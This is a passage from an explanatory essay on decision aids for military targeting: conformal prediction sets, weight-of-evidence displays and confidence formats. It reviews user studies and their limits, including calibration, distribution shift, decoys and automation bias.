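The method works because, when engineers rank a new contact's score with nine past scores from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest past score. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if the software's confidence is badly calibrated. Bad confidence scores make the lists longer, but the lists still contain the correct answer at the chosen rate.

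### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The rate is an average over many contacts, not the chance that the list on the screen includes the correct identity. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied research wrongly describes it as a personalised measure of uncertainty. If nine contacts in ten are airliners, lists that include the correct identity for 85% of airliners and only 35% of other contacts still reach 80% overall. An officer could then miss most of the fighters even though the software met its required rate. Engineers can require a minimum rate for each group, but this takes more past cases.

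Short lists can mislead in the same way. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the method gives no guarantee for lists with a single label, so an officer who sees only "fighter" can't assume the label is right 80% of the time.

The average also covers different possible samples of past cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on samples that are too small because the guarantee holds for any sample size. With nine past contacts, the cut-off has a one in twenty chance of a true long-run rate below 57% instead of 80%. With 999 contacts, it has the same chance of a rate below about 78%.

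The guarantee fails if new contacts differ from past ones in ways that affect their scores. Engineers might choose a cut-off using peacetime recordings and then use it in a war, when aircraft fly differently and opponents jam radars. Some newer methods adjust the cut-off as errors are found, but somebody has to find out the contacts' true identities to detect those errors. The list also can't include a type of aircraft that the software has no label for.

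Even a sound list does not give the probability of each label, so an officer who reads "fighter, airliner" has no probability to compare with a threshold for firing.

### Do people do better with a list?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested 450 online participants on three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no aid, 50 saw the software's top three answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

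In all three tasks, people shown prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people always shown three answers. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with prediction sets and 55% with three answers. Prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed. Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the researchers had said it would contain the correct one, so they seem to have relied on the sets roughly as much as they should.

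The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, and they helped most when they contained only one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the software giving a single answer when it was confident, rather than from showing alternatives when it was unsure. Cresswell and colleagues did not test a group that always saw one answer. In the emotion task, the software's top answer was right 67% of the time, so people with sets would have scored higher by accepting it every time. The software also tended to lower people's accuracy on objects it recognised poorly.

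*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested both single answers and sets of answers. In the study, 600 online participants each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no advice, the top answer with its confidence score, the top ten answers with scores, or a set designed to include the correct label 95% of the time. Twelve of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, distortions that were absent from the software's training images.

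On ordinary photographs that the software found hard, people were right 74% of the time with sets averaging eight labels, 65% with the top ten labels and 56% with the top answer alone, although the margins of error overlapped. When the sets averaged about 50 labels, accuracy fell to 53%. On altered photographs that the software still found easy, people were most accurate with the single answer, at 90% compared with 80% for the sets. The results for hard altered photographs were very different.

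| Hard altered photographs | No advice | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

With unfamiliar images, people did worse with a single answer than with no advice. The top answer was right for only one of these 20 photographs, while the sets contained the right label for 18. The sets did well because they grew when the software was unsure, but nothing guaranteed that they would grow enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the sets still contained the right label around 80% of the time for other samples of altered images, and a different kind of change could reduce that rate further. A list of 91 labels was also no better than no list.

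*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* later checked whether the extra labels are reasonable by comparing the sets with the labels that several experts considered possible for the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones. In a targeting aid, officers who often see unlikely entries could learn to ignore the end of the list, where an airliner might sometimes appear.

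Designers must also decide whether people may choose an answer not on the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people did better when the system made them choose from the list than when they could choose freely. But Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show that this rule sometimes prevents people from giving a right answer they would have found alone, and that designs that gain more accuracy can cause more of this harm. An officer should always be able to reject the whole list, because on the Vincennes such a rule would have excluded "possible COMAIR" if the software had listed only military aircraft.

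In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), a person first proposes a set of answers, without probabilities, and the AI then refines it. This uses what the person knows and lets the AI add answers they missed.

### Evidence for hypotheses that the person chooses

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, wants to give the person still more control. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend an answer. It can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which hypotheses to examine and can ask for the evidence for and against each, or what favours one over another. The Navy's basis for assessment panel was a forerunner, although it accompanied the system's own threat assessment.

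Miller argues that even when an aid explains its recommendation, people still have to accept or reject that recommendation. Some follow it too readily, and others reject it because they resent losing control. If the aid supplies only evidence, people have to rely on the evidence.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such an aid around "weight of evidence". This is the logarithm of how many times more likely an item of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Weights for independent items add up, and adding the logarithm of the prior odds gives the posterior odds. For the hypothesis that the radar contact is a fighter, using base-10 logarithms:

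| | How much it multiplies the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds (a prior of 2%) | 0.02 | −1.69 |
| No transponder reply | 34 | +1.53 |
| Heading towards the ship | 2 | +0.30 |
| **Total** | **1.4 to 1, or 58%** | **+0.14** |

This avoids two faults of the ACH matrix by counting supporting evidence and giving strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. It also shows the risk of displaying evidence without the prior. An officer who saw only the transponder and the heading would see two items in favour of a fighter and none against. Together they multiply the odds of a fighter by 68, but the low prior cancels most of that increase, so the prior should have its own line on the screen.

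In experiments by Le and colleagues, people who used this aid made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were slightly more likely than those with a recommendation to underuse the AI when it would have helped. They also used this aid in a noticeably different way from the other two. A later tool, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), applies the idea to images by showing which features of a photograph count for or against different skin cancer diagnoses.

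People who choose the hypotheses themselves cannot ask about an explanation they have not thought of. A crew convinced that it faces an F-14 may ask only about F-14s. It would still see the evidence against that identification, but officers in the Navy's later studies tended to explain away conflicting cues. This is another reason to show the leading harmless explanation from the start.

### Decimals, traffic lights and confidence that is too low

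When an aid ranks several answers, the way it shows its confidence can affect people's choices. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people matched customers' emails to prepared replies. An AI ranked eight replies for each email and showed its confidence as either a decimal or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, it ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

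| Confidence in the first and second replies | Lights | Right with decimals | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

The lights seem to have misled people when the right reply was red, and helped when both replies were yellow and people had to choose for themselves. In the second case, the decimals may have misled people by making 0.57 look like the better choice. The researchers suggest similar explanations, but two emails are too few to establish them, and one email may have been harder than the other. The groups also differed on an email for which the AI's first choice was right, and nobody has explained why. Even so, the results suggest that coloured lights, like words such as "high" and "medium", can exaggerate or hide differences in probability.

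Another experiment seems to challenge the rule that displayed confidence should be well calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. After 100 practice images with feedback, they worked with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

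Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. When people in this group put the chance of cancer at 90%, the true rate was about two-thirds at first and about three-quarters after they had worked with the AI. Their ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than the other groups' did. They had mainly learned to give less extreme answers, which suits beginners who are right about 70% of the time. The well-calibrated AI correctly gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for most images, and a beginner who gave similarly extreme answers would be overconfident.

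This finding applies to training, because it concerns people's judgement after they stop using the AI. It does not support showing an officer a false probability during an engagement. If the threshold for firing is 91% and the screen shows 80% when the right figure is 95%, the officer may let an attacker through. A simulator could still show trainees more cautious figures, provided they know the real system will show different ones.

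### From volunteers to targeting staff

Some of these experiments differ from military work far more in the consequences of a mistake than in time pressure. Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 75 seconds per photograph, close to the 72 seconds per decision implied by the claims about Maven. But a volunteer lost 25 cents for any wrong label. The experiments therefore measure how often people are right, not whether they become more careful when a possible answer is "airliner" or "school".

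Volunteers also had more help in learning when to trust the aid, because Cresswell and colleagues showed them the right answer after every trial. They also made every category equally common in both the past cases and the test, but real airspace is rarely so evenly mixed. A cut-off chosen for one mix may miss its target rate in another, and an officer may not find out for months.

Deception is a harder problem than blur or snow. Those make the software less confident, so its prediction sets grow longer, which alerts the user. A good decoy makes the software more confident in a wrong answer. If the software labels an inflatable missile launcher as real with a confidence of 0.95, the prediction set contains only that wrong label, and the short set suggests certainty. None of these experiments included an opponent trying to fool the software, so the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found for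 unfamiliar images can't be assumed to extend to decoys.

Training probably helps, as the cadets' results suggest, but it does not remove automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians, who made treatment decisions with no AI, with all of an AI's predictions, or with the potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more cases that needed attention. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no working system could do. Maven may also withhold some predictions, if it leaves vehicles below a confidence threshold unmarked.

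Of the groups, these clinicians are the most like targeting staff because they are professionals used to making decisions with serious consequences. But clinicians often learn later what was wrong with a patient, whereas Central Command could not say for certain whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.
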